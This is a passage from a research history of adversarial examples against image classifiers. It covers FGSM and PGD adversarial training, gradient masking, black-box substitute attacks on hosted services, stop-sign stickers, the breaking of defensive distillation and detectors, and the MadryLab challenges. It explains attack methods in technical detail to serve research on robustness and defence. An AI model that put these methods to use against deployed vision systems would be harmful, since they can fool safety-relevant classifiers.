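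To test the idea, they took a CIFAR-10 image, say of a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it a cat. They added the altered image to a new training set with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the data. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When they chose the new labels at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they instead relabelled each class as one particular other class, so that anything the network learned from the visible shapes would count against it, it still scored 43.7%.

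This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain useful information. That also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data should find the same faint patterns. The finding doesn't rule out the linear argument, which is about how small changes add up, not why a network gives weight to particular patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there could be other causes.

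In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe the theory of non-robust features as widely accepted but incomplete. They studied adversarial examples that fool one network but not copies trained from different random starting points. When they applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network classified about 86% of these examples correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial examples still fooled it about 95% of the time. The examples that fool only one network seem to exploit its quirks, and they were most common when the attack could make only small changes to the image.

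Two works from 2025 investigate whether adversarial examples arise from how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. As in the 2014 argument, many effects that are harmless alone add up when someone aligns them.

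Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial models became easier to attack as superposition increased, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could measure superposition only indirectly in an ImageNet network and could not change it, so they could not tell how much of the network's vulnerability it caused. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained artificial models and varied how similar the overlap between features was from one model to another. Attack transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as the overlap became more alike. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the older explanations. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus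 on the basic mechanism.

### Training on one-step examples

FGSM was useful whether or not the explanation behind it was complete. Generating adversarial examples with L-BFGS had been too slow for extensive experiments with training. Goodfellow and colleagues could now produce new examples at every training step, using the loss

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x_adv, y).

Half of the loss comes from the ordinary image and half from its FGSM version. Training recomputes the FGSM version as the parameters change, so the network always trains on attacks against its current state.

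"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" began by reporting the effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy, as Szegedy and colleagues had. Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five training runs. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

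This time they also measured resistance to attack. At ε = 0.25, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. To check that the improvement didn't come merely from training on altered images, they trained control networks with random noise. Adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel gave an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples. Drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%, slightly worse than training without noise. This fits the linear argument, since random changes mostly cancel out and seldom produce a difficult case.

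The adversarially trained network was still overconfident. When an adversarial example did fool it, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

### What one-step training did not protect against

The 17.9% figure measures resistance to one weak attack. Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step training to a large ImageNet network and tested it against attacks that took many small steps. The attacks pushed each image towards the class that the network considered least likely. With a budget of 16/255, the results were:

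| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many small steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step examples protected the network almost completely against attacks of that kind, but barely helped against the harder many-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't help.

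They also found a flaw in the scoring. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it. Some of their networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered photographs. When they re-examined the 2014 MNIST network, they found this effect in at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to account for the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

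*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why one-step training can make a network seem more robust than it is. The training rewards a network for low loss on the examples that FGSM finds. A network can achieve this by resisting every change within the budget, or by making its loss surface curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. In the second case, FGSM produces weak examples while damaging ones remain nearby. This effect, called gradient masking, was an unintended result of the training.

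Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network. The one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. Taking a small random step first, to get away from the sharply curved region, raised the rate to 64.8% with the same limit on the total change to the image. One-step examples made for a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3%, so the one-step attack worked better without the target's gradient than with it. Tramèr and colleagues saw a hint of this in the 2014 results, where the adversarially trained MNIST network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made for the original network and 17.9% on examples made for itself.

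Adding the random step to training did not fix the problem. An MNIST network trained that way classified over 90% of randomised one-step examples correctly, but only 18% of examples from a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had much more success in 2017 by training on many-step examples.

### A defence that made the network easier to attack

Gu and Rigazio, working separately at a Panasonic laboratory, approached the problem in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls their method perhaps one of the earliest defences proposed after Szegedy and colleagues' discovery.

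They first tried to clean the images before classifying them, by training an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals. This reduced the error of a network with two layers of 100 units on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 2.3%. The same autoencoder also cleaned most examples made for other networks.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked their own defence. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, so an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through both. Against this attack, the combination was easier to fool than the classifier alone. The average distortion needed fell from 0.084 to 0.049, and for a convolutional network it fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

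Gu and Rigazio's alternative, the Deep Contractive Network, adds a training penalty that discourages each layer's output from changing sharply with its input. This raised the distortion needed to fool the 100-unit network from 0.084 to 0.107, but its error on unaltered images also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%. The attack still succeeded on every image. Gu and Rigazio considered adversarial examples unavoidable and aimed only to make the smallest successful change more noticeable. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that these networks showed reasonable robustness against L-BFGS attacks, but that many stronger attacks appeared afterwards.

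### Why the founding papers cannot settle the question

Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. each demonstrated adversarial examples and proposed a remedy in the same paper. Researchers who later cited either paper may have been alarmed by the failure, encouraged by the improvement, or both, so the papers' influence does not show whether alarm or encouragement drew researchers to the field.

The demonstration of the flaw and the training remedy are especially hard to separate in the 2014 paper, because FGSM was both the attack and the method that made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Goodfellow and colleagues presented the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it" and named Gu and Rigazio among those who had already taken the first steps. In the 2013 paper, the demonstration was much stronger than the training result, which took up one paragraph and concerned accuracy on ordinary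 inputs.

Gu and Rigazio are a more informative case because they started work on defences without a successful one to follow. They wrote before Goodfellow and colleagues had published the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%. They built on the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which described a failure and offered some ideas for training but gave no evidence that any method made a deep network harder to fool.

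## Physical attacks and the first failed defences, 2015 to 2017

In most of the attacks of 2013 and 2014, the attacker knew the network and could set every pixel of its input. Over the next three years, some researchers showed that attacks could work without either advantage, while others published defences. A few did both, including Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, who led the work on the period's best-known defence and on an attack that got past it.

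### Attacking a model through a copy

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the parameters secret and return only labels. Biggio and colleagues had already shown, for PDF detectors, that an attacker can train a substitute on the target's outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this method against deep networks hosted online, with very little data of their own.

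The attacker collects a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute network on the answers. The substitute then helps to choose the next questions. For each image x that the target labelled y, the attacker creates a new one,

x_new = x + λ × sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)),

where F_y(x) is the probability that the substitute gives to y, and λ is the size of the step. This moves the image in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive, where the target's answer is most informative. The attacker has the new images labelled, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. When Papernot and colleagues tried asking about random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful.

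For their main test they uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a service that trained a classifier automatically without revealing its design. The classifier was about 95% accurate. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate, but FGSM examples made on them fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% and 78.72% of the time. Evidently a substitute doesn't need to be accurate if its decision boundaries resemble the target's.

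Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial digits, respectively, after attackers had queried each one only 800 times. The attackers crafted the digits on substitutes for these classifiers, which were logistic regression models and therefore linear. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that either a deep network or logistic regression could serve as a substitute for every kind of classifier studied except decision trees.

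The perturbation limit in these tests, ε = 0.3, was large even for MNIST, and changes of that size would be obvious in most photographs. The target models were also simple. Imitating a bigger model takes more data and computing, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) judged that only a few companies could build a substitute for the language model GPT-3.

### Photographs of printed images

A camera blurs an image, shifts its colours and adds noise, so it might well erase a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) with an office printer and a phone. They made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs for Google's Inception v3 image classifier, printed them, photographed the pages by hand and gave the cropped pictures to the classifier. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive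 this process.

They compared FGSM with two many-step attacks, one moving away from the correct class and the other towards the least likely one. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With a budget of 16/255, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Attack | Adversarial images, before printing | Photographs of adversarial images | Photographs of unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
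| Many steps, away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on images fed directly to the classifier, but it worked worst on photographs of printed images. Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. It was 12.5% for FGSM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggested that many-step attacks rely on finer adjustments, which the camera destroys. Choosing only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence made FGSM more effective, cutting accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%, but it made the least-likely-class attack less effective, with accuracy at 87.5%.

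Smaller budgets worked less well. At 2/255, FGSM lowered accuracy on photographs only from 65.7% to 54.5%. The tests also used ordinary indoor light and a camera pointed almost straight at the page, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the images seem to work only in such limited settings. The main experiments assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the network, but some of the printed images also fooled a different classifier in a phone app. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this live at the GeekPwn hacking contest.

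They expected attacks that accounted for the camera to succeed more often. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this with a small test, which used 113 photographs of printouts of six images. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, but when the attack computed its loss from the classifier's outputs on the photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

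### Glasses, road signs and a turtle

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition in 2016 by printing a perturbation on the frames of a pair of glasses. They could change only the part of the image that the frames covered, but could change it a lot. Kurakin and colleagues contrast this with their own attack, which made a small change to every pixel. Sharif and colleagues also designed the pattern to survive printing. Their non-printability score multiplies a colour's distances from each colour the printer can produce, so it is zero for any printable colour. The attack tries to keep the total score of the pattern's pixels low. The glasses worked when lighting, pose and distance from the camera varied little.

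A road sign is harder to attack because a passing car sees it from changing distances and angles, and the attacker can't control the background. In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued from experiments that physical attacks would not easily survive such changes. Two groups soon produced attacks that did, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

Athalye and colleagues made one perturbation work under many simulated changes of viewpoint, and then 3D-printed the altered objects. The best known is a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The other group, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, objected that simulated changes can miss real physical effects, and that the printed objects were small replicas. They attacked full-sized road signs and added real photographs to the simulation. Their method solves

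min over δ of λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target).

The xᵢ are images of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. M is a mask that confines the change δ to chosen patches of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and resizes the patches to match each image. NPS is the non-printability score, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. Because the loss is an average, one set of stickers has to work across all the views.

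Eykholt and colleagues decided where to put the stickers by first letting the attack change any part of the sign, under a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. This showed them which areas were most vulnerable. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. The attackers had built both classifiers and knew their parameters.

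Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues had attacked classifiers that received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to both find the sign in a whole scene and identify it. Eykholt and colleagues accepted the distinction, said detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and reported that they had since extended the attack to the YOLO detector. Lu and colleagues thanked them for sharing data and commenting on the manuscript.

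The stickers therefore answered the original objection about distance and angle, at least when the attacker knew the classifier. They didn't show that a complete driving system would run a stop sign. They were also easy to see, and an attacker would have to alter each sign separately. *Adversarial camera stickers* avoided the need to alter signs by putting a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera instead.

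### Defensive distillation

While these attacks were appearing, a defence called distillation seemed to work very well. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack.

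The method depends on how a network produces probabilities. It first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. If the logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0% at T = 1, but 42%, 33% and 25% at T = 20.

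Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels, with the temperature set high.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are called soft labels. For an untidy 7, the soft label might be 60% "7" and 40% "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

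Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, and Papernot and colleagues hoped this would stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly. An ordinary label for the untidy 7 would push the network towards complete confidence that the image is a 7.

They tested the defence with their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each network, they tried to get 100 images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values per image. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

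The gradients that the attack followed had almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images after distillation, compared with 8 images before. The formula for the gradient helps to explain this. For class i and pixel value xⱼ, it is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) × Fᵢ × Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

Papernot and colleagues pointed to the factor 1/T, which makes the network less sensitive at high temperatures. The temperature is set back to 1 after training, but they believed the weights would preserve the lower sensitivity and said this needed further analysis.

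They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal and it wasn't clear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found a different reason for the tiny gradients. To be confident at a temperature of 100, a network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. In their experiments, distillation raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature drops back to 1, logits that large saturate the softmax, which makes its gradients tiny.

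In the three-class example, the logits would become 1,000, 500 and 0. The probability of the second class would be about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Every term in the gradient formula then has a factor of zero, so the computed gradient is zero. The logits still change when the image changes, but the conversion to probabilities hides this, which makes distillation another case of gradient masking.

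Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a small change δ that makes the network choose a target class t, by solving

min over δ of ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ), subject to x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ,

with

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The first part of f is the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others. It is positive while another class is ahead and falls to zero when the target catches up. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target should get. With κ = 0 the attack stops trying to raise the target's lead once the label changes, so that it can concentrate on making δ smaller. A larger κ produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

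This has the same form as Szegedy and colleagues' search, but with f in place of the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible functions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and grows rapidly further away, so no single value of c works for the whole search. The gap between logits changes much more steadily.

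The same choice also made distillation ineffective against the attack. Because f is computed from the logits, its gradient doesn't pass through the saturated softmax and doesn't vanish. A distilled network's logits are about 100 times larger, but the attack searches for a suitable c for each image, which can compensate for the change of scale.

The attack found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks under each of three measures of distortion. Distillation did make the attack slightly harder. For a randomly chosen target class, the average ℓ2 distortion rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature, which had seemed to strengthen the defence greatly, had no effect on the distortion needed on MNIST.

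Even some of the older attacks needed only a small repair to work against distillation. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack work again. The attack that Papernot and colleagues had used was originally designed to use the logits, but they had switched it to the probabilities when they tested distillation. Carlini and Wagner found that the original version also failed, for a different reason. It gives a change in the logit of a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in the logit of a leading class, and distillation magnifies that mistake. They could not explain why FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T.

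Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ = 40, and almost all of them transferred to a distilled one. In their black-box study, Papernot and colleagues found that examples made on a substitute network fooled distilled networks at every temperature they tried, and concluded that defences which only protect against tiny changes are a form of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to test it directly with a strong attack, then check that high-confidence examples from an undefended model do not transfer to it.

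### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving difficult, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, all published within about a year.

Three of the detectors used a neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data as a combination of patterns, ordered from most to least variable. Two applied other statistical tests. The last two checked whether the label changed when the defender blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

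Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first did not know that there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters. To attack with full knowledge, they usually merged the classifier and detector into one function. For a classifier with N classes and a detector whose output Z_D is positive when it raises an alarm, they defined an extra class with the score

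(Z_D(x) + 1) × (highest logit of the classifier).

The combined function outputs the extra class when the detector flags an input. An attacker who makes it output an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the 2016 attack can do this without modification.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | All attacks succeeded; distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
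| Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | All attacks succeeded; distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeded; distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded by avoiding the minor components |
| Classifier that sees only the main components | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
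| PCA of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Already ineffective |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Missed a set of 100 altered digits | Already ineffective |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | On MNIST, distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement when units switch off at random | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded; distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68 |
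| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No extra distortion needed |

The detector based on PCA of the image relied on a quirk of MNIST. The border pixels of a natural digit are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to make them slightly positive. The detector was picking up this difference, which an attacker could avoid by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the method found no difference between natural and adversarial images on that dataset.

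The random-switching detector was the strongest of the ten. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, which used the merged function. They realised that the detector measured disagreement using probabilities, which gave their optimiser the same trouble as before, so they switched to logits and attacked many randomly thinned copies of the network at once. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the distortion had to be about five times larger than usual but was still imperceptible. They described the detector as the only one they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

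The third attacker, who lacked the detector's parameters, did nearly as well by training a substitute on separate data. High-confidence examples transferred 98% of the time in several of these tests.

Many of the original evaluations had relied on weak attacks. The detector that examined inner layers caught 99% of FGSM examples but performed much worse against the 2016 attack, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner urged researchers to use strong attacks that take many steps, and to show that a fully informed attacker fails. They also urged them to test on more than MNIST and to report false-alarm rates alongside detection rates, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Finally, they asked researchers to release their source code. They had needed to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the creators had not released theirs, even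 when asked.

### What a newcomer could work on

The physical attacks gave newcomers a threat they could explain to anyone and many things to try next. Kurakin and colleagues suggested attacking other physical objects and other kinds of learning system, and designing attacks that modelled the camera. The equipment could be just a printer and a phone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* credits the printed photographs and the glasses with having "ignited the discussion" of physical adversarial examples. This is some evidence that vivid demonstrations attracted attention, but the paper doesn't say how many researchers changed topic as a result.

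The defences gave newcomers a more definite kind of project. For example, they could try to improve on or refute the claim that distillation cut attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% on a small public dataset. Carlini and Wagner released code for both of their studies, and software libraries were making the standard attacks easier to run. A refutation could also contribute something new, as when Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation became a test for later defences.

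The order of events suggests that researchers kept proposing defences without waiting for one that worked. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner cited eight papers on classifying adversarial examples correctly and seven on detecting them, and wrote that no defence had yet succeeded at classifying them correctly. Most of the detection papers appeared in 2017, after attacks had already broken distillation.

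But researchers at the time were responding to reported results, which often looked successful. For much of a year, distillation seemed to have nearly solved the problem on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner themselves described the early analysis of it as very promising. Several detectors also had detection rates close to 100% against the attacks their creators tried. The hope of a solution may therefore have attracted researchers before any defence justified that hope.

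## Adversarial training as a defence that held, from 2017

In June 2017, a month after Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors, Mądry and colleagues at MIT published a defence that preserved much of a network's accuracy under attack. They trained on many-step adversarial examples, an approach Kurakin and colleagues had tried on ImageNet the year before without success. Mądry and colleagues used smaller datasets and networks that were large for the task.

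### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in 1939. Two groups had applied versions of this formulation to neural networks in 2015, but considered only one-step attacks. One reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

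The min-max objective does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute this loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it.

### Projected gradient descent

Their approximation was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats a small FGSM step, returning to the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues give the update as

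x_new = clip( x_old + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x_old, y)), x − ε, x + ε ),

where x is the original image and α is the step size. The clip function performs the projection. It resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is too long.

A linear model with two inputs is simple enough to work through two steps by hand. The score is 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.4, and a positive score means class A. The loss on a class A example is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The original input, (0.6, 0.3), is in class A and has a score of 0.4, so the model classifies it correctly. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can move x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The step size is 0.08.

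| Stage | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Random start | (0.65, 0.28) | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| After step 1 | (0.57, 0.36) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.49, 0.44) | −0.32 | 0.87 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.50, 0.40) | −0.20 | 0.80 |

At the random start, the gradient of the loss is about (−1.38, 0.69). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attack lowers x₁ by 0.08 and raises x₂ by 0.08. The signs are the same at the second step, which takes both inputs outside the budget. The projection brings them back to the corner at (0.5, 0.4), where the model gives the wrong class.

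On this model, FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step, because the gradient of a linear score points in the same direction everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes from point to point, and PGD can adjust because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, and there could be a much higher one elsewhere in the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand those attacks too. They compared limiting the attacker to gradients with the assumption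 in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing power. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out an isolated higher maximum.

### The training loop

Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Run PGD on each image against the current parameters. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10.
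4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered images, and update the parameters to lower that loss.
5. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

The update in step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this under certain conditions, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. Training a neural network this way doesn't meet those conditions, partly because rectified linear units aren't differentiable at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

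In the two-input example, one such update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from (4, −2) to about (4.03, −1.98) and the constant from −1.4 to about −1.35. The score at the adversarial point rises from −0.20 to −0.12, so the model still misclassifies the point, but by a smaller margin.

A tester can restart PGD from many random points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

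### Why the networks had to be larger

Suppose a straight line separates two groups of points. To be robust in the ℓ∞ norm, a classifier also has to keep a whole square around each point on the correct side, and a straight line may cut through some of the squares. The boundary then has to bend around them, which takes a more flexible model.

Mądry and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where they started with a network that had only two filters in its first layer and kept doubling its size. When they trained the smallest networks against PGD, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had made them accurate. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider. Every attack in this table had a budget of 8/255.

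| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

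The choice of training attack mattered most, since networks trained on FGSM examples had 0% accuracy against PGD at either size. With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 2.1.

The MNIST results were much better. With ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 93.2% against 40-step PGD, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. An ordinary network of the same design had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% against FGSM.

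The digits themselves partly explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those three set pixels below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect. Thresholds offer less protection for photographs, because few are as close to black and white as the digits. Thresholding was also not the whole defence. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

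They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but concluded that secure neural networks were within reach.

### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues then invited outsiders to attack their networks. They released the training code and the design of each network but kept the parameters secret. An entry consisted of all 10,000 test images, each altered within the budget.

The organisers started the leaderboard on MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) with their own attacks, the best of which reduced the network's accuracy to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr, lead author of "Ensemble Adversarial Training", lowered this to 94.36% the next day. A week later he reached 93.54% by running PGD against three copies of the network that he had adversarially trained himself. In September an entry called AdvGAN, which used a neural network to generate the perturbations, reached 92.76%, the lowest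 score of this stage. On MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), no outside entry appeared on the secret-parameter leaderboard, and the organisers' own 63.39% remained the lowest score.

In late 2017 MadryLab published the secret parameters and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. These are some of the successive records on MNIST:

| Date | Entrant | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Organisers (100-step PGD, 50 restarts) | 89.62% |
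| May 2018 | Samarth Gupta | 88.85% |
| January 2019 | Shiqi Wang | 88.59% |
| August 2019 | Sven Gowal | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Francesco Croce | 88.25% |
| October 2020 | Chen Wan | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Siyuan Yi | 88.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the organisers' PGD attack left the model with 47.04% accuracy. Tianhang Zheng lowered this to 44.71% in August 2018, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) lowered it to 44.03%. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reported 44.00%, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

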